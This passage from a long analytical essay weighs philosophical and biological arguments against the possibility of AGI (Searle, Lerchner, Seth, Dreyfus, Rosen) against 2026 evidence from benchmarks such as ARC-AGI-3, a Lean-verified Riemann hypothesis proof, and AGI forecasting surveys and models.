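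Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is inconclusive, because someone who had memorised such a program might be running a second mind without sharing its knowledge, much as one computer can run another's software without mixing up their files. The size of the program also makes intuitions about the room unreliable. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce a word or part of one. At one operation a second, the man would need over 6,000 years to do the same.

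Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. As Bishop and Nasuto recount, Searle replied that the camera would only feed more symbols into the room. He also pointed out that these critics now agreed with him that understanding took more than a program.

AGI could be possible whichever side is right. Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so his argument can't show that no program could do this. A room that could also discuss physics, plan a wedding and learn a new card game as well as an educated adult would pass the verbal part of any performance test.

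Searle also accepted that a machine could really think. He regarded the brain as a machine, and held that an artificial one could think if it had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". He considered it obvious that a manufactured nervous system sufficiently like a human one could think. He never said exactly what the necessary powers are, but he didn't claim that only nature could produce them.

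His comparison with weather gives only limited support to scepticism about AGI. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, because wetness requires water, but a simulated calculator gives real answers and a program that simulates a chess player makes real moves. Much intellectual work, such as proving a theorem or drafting a contract, produces information, which is just as usable when it comes from a simulation. Physical work also needs a body, which a simulation could control.

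Some arguments about understanding do imply that a system will fail at particular tasks. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages without ever seeing what they describe. When an islander under attack from a bear asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help. The argument concerns systems that learn only from the form of language, so it doesn't apply to a robot that can also see and handle sticks. Its prediction has also held up poorly, because chatbots trained largely on text now answer questions of this kind sensibly.

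### Maps and mapmakers

Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computers can't be conscious, basing the argument on what a computation is. He works at Google DeepMind but isn't speaking for the company (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

Suppose a device moves from one physical state, *p*, to another, *p′*. It carries out a computational step from *A* to *A′* if there is a mapping *f* with

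*f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p′*) = *A′*.

The laws of physics take the device from physical state *p* to *p′*, but Lerchner says they don't supply *f*, the mapping from physical states to symbols. Someone has to decide, for example, that 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts both count as the symbol 1. He calls this person the mapmaker, and argues that a mapmaker must already have experiences to have concepts to assign. Since a computation needs a mapmaker, he calls it the "abstraction fallacy" to suppose that a computation could create one.

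Bishop and Nasuto illustrate the role of the mapping with an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is then true whenever either input is. The gate's physical properties don't determine which function it computes.

But the label doesn't change what the gate does. If an engineer connects it to a lamp that lights at 5 volts, the lamp will light only when both inputs are high, whatever anyone calls them. The same is true of a robot's controller. People could disagree about what it computes and still agree about whether the robot had cooked dinner.

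Ryota Kanai uses this difference to defend machine consciousness in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026). He thinks consciousness depends on a system's actual causal organisation, which exists without an observer. Bishop and Nasuto quote his slogan, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not", and answer that somebody still has to decide which kinds of organisation count, and that two systems could share an organisation while only one was alive. Even if they are right about consciousness, Kanai's distinction is enough to defend the possibility of AGI, which needs only a mechanism that can do the tasks.

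Lerchner expects his argument to let people treat AGI as a "powerful, but inherently non-sentient tool". He denies that consciousness has to be biological, and says an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution.

### Consciousness as a feature of living things

Other sceptics base their case on biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests in *The illusion of conscious AI* that consciousness comes from being alive, not from processing information. The reasoning, as Ball explains in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious*, is that living systems actively maintain themselves, so they have something to lose. Seth thinks people overestimate the chance of conscious AI partly because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans, though that doesn't mean they always do.

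Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) also distinguish intelligence from consciousness in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, published in *Nature* in October. They hold that evidence from neuroscience suggests intelligence alone isn't enough for subjective experience. If they are right, something could be intelligent without being conscious. Their article therefore doesn't support the view that a lack of experience would stop a machine from being intelligent, and fits more easily with the view that it wouldn't.

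Scientists are far from resolving the dispute about consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 70 per cent expected conscious AI by 2100. SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher* describes the work of Tom McClelland, who sees no evidence either that the right computational structure produces consciousness or that consciousness is essentially biological.

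Bishop and Nasuto offer the most detailed biological account. A living cell continually rebuilds the molecular machinery that keeps it alive. They argue that this gives an organism a stake in what happens to it, so hunger matters to an animal in a way that a low battery doesn't matter to a robot. They call a machine whose parts an engineer has made and joined together a "tin-can robot", however sophisticated its sensors and programs.

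One of Bishop and Nasuto's examples is a robot that Kevin Warwick, Nasuto and colleagues described in 2010. Living neurons from a rat's cortex, grown on a grid of electrodes, received signals from the robot's sensors and controlled its movements. Bishop and Nasuto report that the robot showed no sign of agency or understanding, and infer that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. But the neurons also lacked nearly all the structure of a rat's brain and had never learned to do what a rat does, so the experiment can't show which of these absences mattered.

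The "zombie mouse" in their thought experiment finds food, avoids predators and otherwise behaves exactly as a real mouse does, but has no inner life. They use it to show that behaviour does not prove the presence of a mind. But if such a mouse could exist, it would perform as well as a real one without an inner life, and the same might be true of an artificial person.

### Whether unconscious machines must fail at something

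Bishop and Nasuto nevertheless conclude that computation alone can't produce AGI. They connect consciousness to AGI through its effects:

1. Human consciousness changes what happens in the physical world, including what people do.
2. Computation is an observer's description of a physical process, so it has no power to produce these changes.
3. A system whose behaviour comes entirely from computation therefore can't reproduce everything that a conscious person causes.
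4. AGI means replicating human intelligence fully, in every area of life, so computation alone can't achieve it.

They treat the first premise as a serious possibility but not an established fact. The premise is quite plausible, since people talk about their pains, and it would be strange if the pains had nothing to do with what they say. Lerchner adds that saying "I am in pain" moves air, so an experience that causes somebody to say it must have physical effects.

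The second premise rests on a confusion between a description and the thing described. Calling a process a computation has no physical effect, but a computer is a physical object whose currents can turn a motor. Lerchner points out that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything is in pain. A neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. If pain can have effects in a brain because it is part of the physical process there, the physical process in a computer can have effects too, whether or not it involves pain.

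Another weakness in the argument is that something other than consciousness might produce the same behaviour. Pain makes a person pull a hand away from a hot stove, but a robot with a heat sensor can pull its hand away just as fast. A lack of consciousness would make a machine fail at a task only if consciousness affected behaviour in a way that nothing else could.

One of the theories that Bishop and Nasuto cite shows how demanding this is. An impulse that reaches a synapse only sometimes releases a packet of chemical messenger. The neurophysiologist John Eccles, working with Karl Popper and later with the physicist Friedrich Beck, proposed that the mind influences the brain by altering the odds of release. Suppose the usual chance is 25 per cent and a conscious decision raises it to 30. Over 700 impulses, an experimenter would expect about 175 releases without the decision and 210 with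 it. The difference is three standard deviations, large enough to notice. Once scientists had measured how the odds changed, they could add the change to a computer model, which wouldn't have to be conscious.

In Tom Froese's "irruption theory", consciousness acts when physics leaves several futures open, as in moments of choice or creative thought. If consciousness leaves the statistics of brain activity exactly as physics predicts, a simulation that picks outcomes at random with the same statistics will behave just as sensibly. If consciousness changes the statistics, the change could be measured, like the one Eccles proposed. A digital simulation would be unable to copy the effect only if the change followed no computable pattern, which is also the claim in Orch OR.

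Bishop and Nasuto grant that language models can reason, compose and translate, and that their output is often indistinguishable from a competent person's. They say that abilities grounded in a living, embodied existence will remain out of reach, but don't name a task that would test this. Froese's theory suggests testing creativity and new kinds of action. But a machine might fail such tests because it was badly designed, so a sceptic would also need evidence that the failure came from a lack of consciousness.

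Lerchner's example of the heart illustrates a clearer prediction. A mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release hormones as a natural heart does, and he says that patients with mechanical hearts often have subtle deficits as a result. He objects similarly to replacing neurons with chips that copy only their electrical signals. This is a good warning that a crude copy of a brain might perform worse than the original. But doctors can identify a missing hormone and supply it, and engineers could do the same for any chemical signal that turned out to affect behaviour.

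Evidence from brain damage is suggestive at best. People with blindsight, who have lost part of the visual cortex, can often point to objects that they say they can't see, but they rarely use this ability unless someone prompts them. Conscious sight therefore seems to go with more flexible behaviour. But the injury also destroys brain tissue that processes visual information, so these cases don't show whether experience itself makes the difference or whether an unconscious process could support the same flexibility.

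### Skilled coping

Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that AI researchers had misunderstood human skill. Beginners follow rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but experts see what a situation requires and respond without working it out. He called this skilled coping, and thought it depended on having a body and caring about what happened.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart tested whether strong chess players need to reason consciously about every move. They had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which supports the claim that strong players don't need such reasoning. The result is little help in judging whether a computer could do what Kaplan's brain was doing, because his brain might have been calculating without his awareness.

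Dreyfus also argued that intelligent behaviour can't rest on rules alone. A rule such as "brake when something is in the road" has exceptions, and a driver who needed another rule to recognise each exception would need a further rule to apply that one, and so on without end. People avoid this regress because at some point they just respond, but computers do too. A circuit carries out an instruction without needing a further rule for how to do so, and a trained neural network can respond to a picture of a road without any written rule about roads. The argument is a strong objection to programming common sense as a list of explicit rules, which was the dominant method when Dreyfus began writing.

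By 1992 he had turned to neural networks. He doubted that a network would generalise from experience as people do unless it had similar needs and emotions, and a body that could move and be injured like a human one. This could be true of a machine meant to share every human judgement about what is relevant. It is less obvious for AGI, which must be competent but need not find the same things interesting that people do. People who become almost completely paralysed remain intelligent, although they learned much of what they know with a working body.

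Machines can have bodies too. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer, whose work Bishop and Nasuto discuss, showed that simple controllers can produce complicated movement when the body's mechanics help produce it. An ant's gait needs less elaborate control than it appears to, because the mechanics of its legs and the ground help shape it. These findings are a good reason to design a machine's body and controller together, and engineers can do that.

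### Finding new uses for things

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that AGI is out of reach for AI research in its present, algorithmic form. Their argument rests on affordances, the opportunities that an object offers to somebody with a goal. An engine block is part of a car, but it could also hold down papers or crack a coconut. They argue that nobody could list all the possible uses of an object in advance, and that an algorithm therefore can't discover new ones, although organisms can.

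They are right that no complete list exists, but an algorithm doesn't need one. A program can multiply without a list of every possible multiplication. A robot that could estimate weight, hardness and shape could work out that an engine block would crack a coconut even if nobody had ever mentioned the two together. It could also try things and learn from the results.

Roli and his colleagues would answer that the properties that might matter are as impossible to list as the uses. But a robot's possible actions come from a fixed set. Suppose it has 20 joints with 100 positions each and moves them ten times a second. In one minute it makes 12,000 choices, so it has 100¹²⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰, possible sequences of movement. These include every way of cracking a coconut that its body could manage within a minute. The robot could never find a good one by blind search, so it would need to know a great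 deal about how objects behave. That makes the problem one of learning and search, which may be very hard but isn't impossible in principle.

People face the same problem with a limited set of muscles, yet they still find new uses for things. Anyone who claims that no algorithm can do this must hold that organisms use an uncomputable process. The fact that nobody can list all the uses in advance is not evidence of such a process.

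### Building an organism

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that only a living thing would have goals of its own. Bishop and Nasuto rely here on the biologist Robert Rosen, who held that an organism is "closed to efficient causation", meaning that its own activity provides everything needed to make and repair its parts, whereas a robot depends on a factory. They cite a proof by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that a system either has this closure or lacks it, and that adding more mechanical parts can't gradually produce it.

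Even if the proof is sound, it concerns how a system maintains itself, not which tasks it can do. A person who depends on a pacemaker and weekly deliveries of medicine is less self-sufficient than a bacterium but much more intelligent. Researchers also dispute whether Rosen's closure can be computed. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published what they described as a computable expression of it.

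If general intelligence turned out to need a metabolism, engineers could try to build something with one. In 2010 Craig Venter's team made a bacterial genome from laboratory chemicals and put it into a cell of a related species, which then metabolized, grew and divided under the new genome's control. The team still needed an existing cell to start from, and a bacterium is far simpler than a thinking animal.

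## What present AI systems show, and what forecasters assume

People who think that human thought depends on something machines lack usually expect machines to fail at some task because of it. When a machine succeeds at the task, they have to give something up, because these three statements can't all be true:

- The ingredient is necessary for the task.
- The machine lacks the ingredient.
- The machine did the task.

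Ordinary computer chips have no microtubules or metabolism, and every step a program takes on them is computable. If a program running on these chips finds the proof of a difficult theorem, then finding that proof doesn't require microtubules, a metabolism or an uncomputable process, even if human mathematicians use all three.

Someone could reply that the machine didn't really do the task, because it repeated an answer from its training data or a person did the difficult part. This is a better reply than saying that the machine had the ingredient after all, which would give up the argument against AGI by admitting that machines can have it.

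Even a clear success is evidence about only one task. An ingredient that nobody needs for proving theorems might still be necessary for running a company or raising a child. Majumdar adds that a high average score depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose AGI required a success rate of 90 per cent and a system achieved 91. If the designers gave 2 per cent of the marks to a new kind of task that the system always failed, its score would drop to about 89 and it would no longer qualify. People's scores also depend on the mix, so this is a reason to test machines on many kinds of task, not a sign that they lack something people have.

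### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can handle unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built it from turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

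| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. With that same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. OpenAI had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that Sol's low scores came partly from the harness.

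The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. But the Provider Adapter result is more relevant to whether any machine can do the task, because a model with its memory software is still a machine.

Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions they took to complete each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even machines that eventually succeeded would need much more trial and error than people. Astra instead wrote itself short notes about each game's objects and rules. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote programs to find its way through a maze and predict guards' movements.

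ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life. Keeping notes during a game is also different from learning something permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for permanent learning.

### What a benchmark score can hide

Landgrebe and Smith think high scores mostly show how good developers have become at optimising for tests. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, on which the best systems scored about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, partly because models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When other researchers made a new version that included unpublished code, leading models scored only about 23 per cent. Landgrebe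 and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also harder, so earlier exposure to the test problems explains only part of the gap.

Contamination is difficult to rule out. In one study, researchers hid wrong answers from multiple-choice questions, and some models could guess the hidden answers, which suggests that those models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no detection method that works reliably in all circumstances.

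Landgrebe and Smith also object that many of the tests contain mistakes. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of these flaws caused the tests to reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low, so they are a reason to distrust the benchmark but not to think it exaggerated what the models could do.

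Selective reporting makes models look better than they are. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good but chance makes their ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

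They don't claim that bad benchmarks prove AGI impossible, but they predict that machines will fail a test if researchers keep renewing it, withhold it from training and make it hard to optimise for. They think *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, already shows this. In that study, the accuracy of "reasoning" models collapsed when puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi became long enough. But the Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle that was certainly in the models' training data. With 15 discs it takes at least 32,767 moves, so the failures may reflect difficulty keeping track of a very long procedure more than difficulty coping with novelty.

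ARC-AGI-3 is a fairer test of the prediction, and Astra's results count against the prediction. ARC Prize does not publish the games it used for these scores. OpenAI could have trained Astra on the public games or similar ones, which might have taught it useful habits for this type of test. However, a system that uses practice on some games to solve others is coping with material that wasn't in its training data.

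### Mathematics nobody had done

FrontierMath, run by the research institute Epoch AI, is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that its model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest level. Epoch's corrected version of that level has 43 problems, so Astra missed one. But the people who set the problems knew the answers, so a determined sceptic could still suspect a leak.

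An unsolved problem is a better test because there is no known answer to leak. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. These points are closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed.

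Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

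Lean can check Claude's work independently because the two programs work differently. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker is a small program that applies strict logical rules, while Claude works statistically. A persuasive mistake by Claude would still fail Lean's check.

The wider mathematical community is still evaluating the proof. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the argument.

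Contamination can't explain this result, although Claude had learned from a great deal of existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do. A sceptic can more reasonably point to Alpöge's role. He says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then advanced beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for the company that makes Claude, so independent evidence of who did what would be useful. If his account is right, Claude made some of the difficult steps itself, and those steps did not require anything that a computer lacks.

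The proof has less bearing on the Gödel argument, which concerns statements that a given formal system can't prove. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable in a standard system, so a program that listed every possible proof would eventually have found this one. The result matters more to Feferman's point that mathematicians rely on insight instead of listing every possible proof. Such a listing would have taken longer than the stars will last, so Claude must have found the proof another way, and whatever it did was computable.

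OpenAI has also claimed to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, and wrote out the full solution in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* notes that hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress on the problem with Alpöge. That progress built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Cases like this make it difficult to divide the credit between people and machines.

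In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Until mathematicians check those results, it is too early to count all 722 as new theorems.

### Research and ordinary work

Mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a program can check a proof and a model can practise against the checker. Other research has no such checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, and most well-educated adults couldn't produce acceptable AI research either. Still, the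 study is a reason not to assume that a system that can prove theorems can also judge which experiments to believe.

Reliability is another weakness. OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test with questions about real spreadsheets and reports. By OpenAI's count, the model answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A system with a 91 per cent chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt would get about the same result, since 0.91⁵ is roughly 0.62. That accuracy may be good enough for a first draft, but an employer would want an accountant to do better.

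AI systems are also starting to do physical work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. Landgrebe and Smith say no training data could exist for practical intelligence, and sorting parts is a small piece of that intelligence. But it is only one job, and a production line is much more predictable than a kitchen.

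Present systems therefore fall short of AGI in several ways, but a failure is evidence of a missing ingredient only if better design, training and equipment can't fix it. The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. Someone who saw only Sol's score of 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 might have concluded that it couldn't learn the games, but changing two settings tripled its scores.

### Doubting a method

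Many well-known AI sceptics think AGI is possible. The computer scientist Yann LeCun says that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, but he expects machines to reach it eventually by another route. He favours systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. If he is right, companies that rely on language models are wasting a lot of money, but human intelligence doesn't depend on anything that engineers can't reproduce.

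Bui similarly objects only to the architecture of present neural networks. Chollet helped create the ARC tests so that researchers could measure progress towards something better than skill gained from training data.

Unlike people who deny that AGI is possible, these sceptics can say what they would build instead. LeCun has an alternative to language models, but Landgrebe and Smith have none because their objection applies to every method. Journalists sometimes quote LeCun alongside them as if they all agreed. A language model that reached AGI would refute all three, but evidence that language models have reached a limit would support LeCun much more than Landgrebe and Smith.

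### How forecasters assume that AGI is possible

Forecasters who use a mathematical model usually first estimate how much computation AGI would require, and then when developers will be able to afford that much. Whatever figure they choose, they assume that enough computation will produce AGI.

An influential example is the report on "biological anchors" that Ajeya Cotra drafted for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It used several facts about biology to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her evolution anchor was the total computation that all animals' nervous systems had performed since neurons first appeared. She put this at about 10²⁵ operations a second for around 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives

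10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

That is about one operation a second for each neuron, using Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ neurons. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent and relied more on anchors that needed far less computation, such as those for training a network roughly the size of a brain. With her assumptions about spending and the falling price of computing, the median date was about 2050. Two years later she moved her median to 2040.

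Like Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, Cotra's evolution anchor works as an upper limit only if evolving intelligence didn't take extraordinary luck.

Later models use different evidence but still assume that some amount of computation will be enough. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a model by Epoch that estimates the required computation from scaling laws, which show how AI systems improve with more training computation. With its default settings, the model gives a 70 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2050. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much computation would automate a company's programming. To account for the possibility that artificial general intelligence is impossible, a forecaster would have to add a case in which no amount of computation is enough and estimate its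 probability.

### The experts' missing 20 per cent

Forecasters in surveys express more doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

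The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who gave these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and the chance by 2065 at 60 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide to the panel's views, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

It would be a mistake to read the remaining 20 per cent as the chance that AGI is impossible. The Institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as employing people. The 20 per cent therefore includes all of these cases:

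- AGI arrives in 2110.
- A system matches an average adult at everything but doesn't beat the best professionals.
- A system meets the standard but costs ten times as much as human workers.
- Governments ban AGI, or a war stops the research.
- AGI exists, but the experts can't agree that it does.

The last case matters because the question is about the panel's future opinion. Someone certain that AGI will arrive could still answer well below 100 per cent if they expected a long argument about definitions. After an earlier survey of the same panel, critics complained about how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented a question in which experts predicted one another's views. The Institute revised the report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

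Some of the missing probability belongs to later dates. Atkinson combined a set of older forecasts by fitting a curve called a gamma distribution to each. The combined forecast gave an 89 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 and a 90 per cent chance by 2104, so one of the missing 11 percentage points falls between those years. Under a gamma distribution, the chance that AGI has arrived always rises towards 100 per cent, so this method could not have produced any chance that AGI never arrives, whatever the forecasters believed.

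A few surveys have offered "never" as an answer. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people when the chance of a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The share who answered "never" was 1.2 per cent for the 10 per cent level, 4.1 per cent for the 50 per cent level and 16.5 per cent for the 90 per cent level. Only the first figure comes close to counting people who thought AGI impossible, because someone who says the chance will never reach 90 per cent may still think AGI more likely than not.

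Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference, which asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41 per cent said "never". The respondents were different people, and the question set a higher standard, since "every aspect" might include feelings or consciousness.

Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on forecasts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that the respondents may have imagined a world that still employed human priests, or may not have thought carefully. It adds that doing AI research and forecasting its progress take different skills.

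Experts have recently been too cautious about some questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. If Alpöge's proof counts, this happened about a year after the forecast. That is a reason to expect AGI earlier than the experts do, but it is weaker evidence on whether a machine can overcome the last obstacles at all.

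### Updating a belief about an ingredient

Bayes' rule shows how much a result like Alpöge's proof should change someone's mind. It multiplies the probability they gave each hypothesis beforehand by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that general intelligence needs an ingredient no built system could have, and is undecided about whether difficult mathematics needs it too. They then learn that by the end of 2026 a computer has made some of the hardest steps in proving a famous conjecture. They think there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing this evidence even if mathematics needs the ingredient, because Alpöge may have contributed more than he thinks.

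| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics needs the ingredient | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| General intelligence needs it, but mathematics doesn't | 10% | 50% | 5% | 11% |
| There is no such ingredient | 80% | 50% | 40% | 88% |

The total probability that human intelligence depends on an ingredient no machine could have falls from 20 per cent to 12. The proof makes it very unlikely that mathematics needs such an ingredient. But the proof is equally likely whether there is no ingredient or one that affects only other abilities, so ten more like it would hardly change the total.

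Suppose, again for illustration, that if there is no such ingredient, the chance of AGI is 50 per cent by 2050 and 85 per cent by 2100. Multiplying these figures by 80 per cent gives the forecast before the proof, and by 88 per cent the forecast after it.

| Outcome | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050 | 40% | 44% |
| AGI between 2051 and 2100 | 28% | 31% |
| AGI is possible, but nobody builds it by 2100 | 12% | 13% |
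| An ingredient makes AGI impossible | 20% | 12% |

After the proof, this person gives a 25 per cent chance of no AGI by 2100, but only about half of that comes from believing that AGI may be impossible. The calculation keeps the forecast dates fixed for a world where human intelligence has no ingredient that machines must lack, although the proof would also be a reason to move those dates earlier.

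The outcome depends heavily on how likely a person thought each hypothesis was at the start. Someone who begins 90 per cent sure that the mind has an ingredient that mathematics doesn't need, and divides the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, ends up 94 per cent sure of it. This reasoning is correct, because that hypothesis doesn't imply that computers would fail at mathematics. But unless the person can name a task that does need the ingredient, no success by a machine will count as evidence against it.
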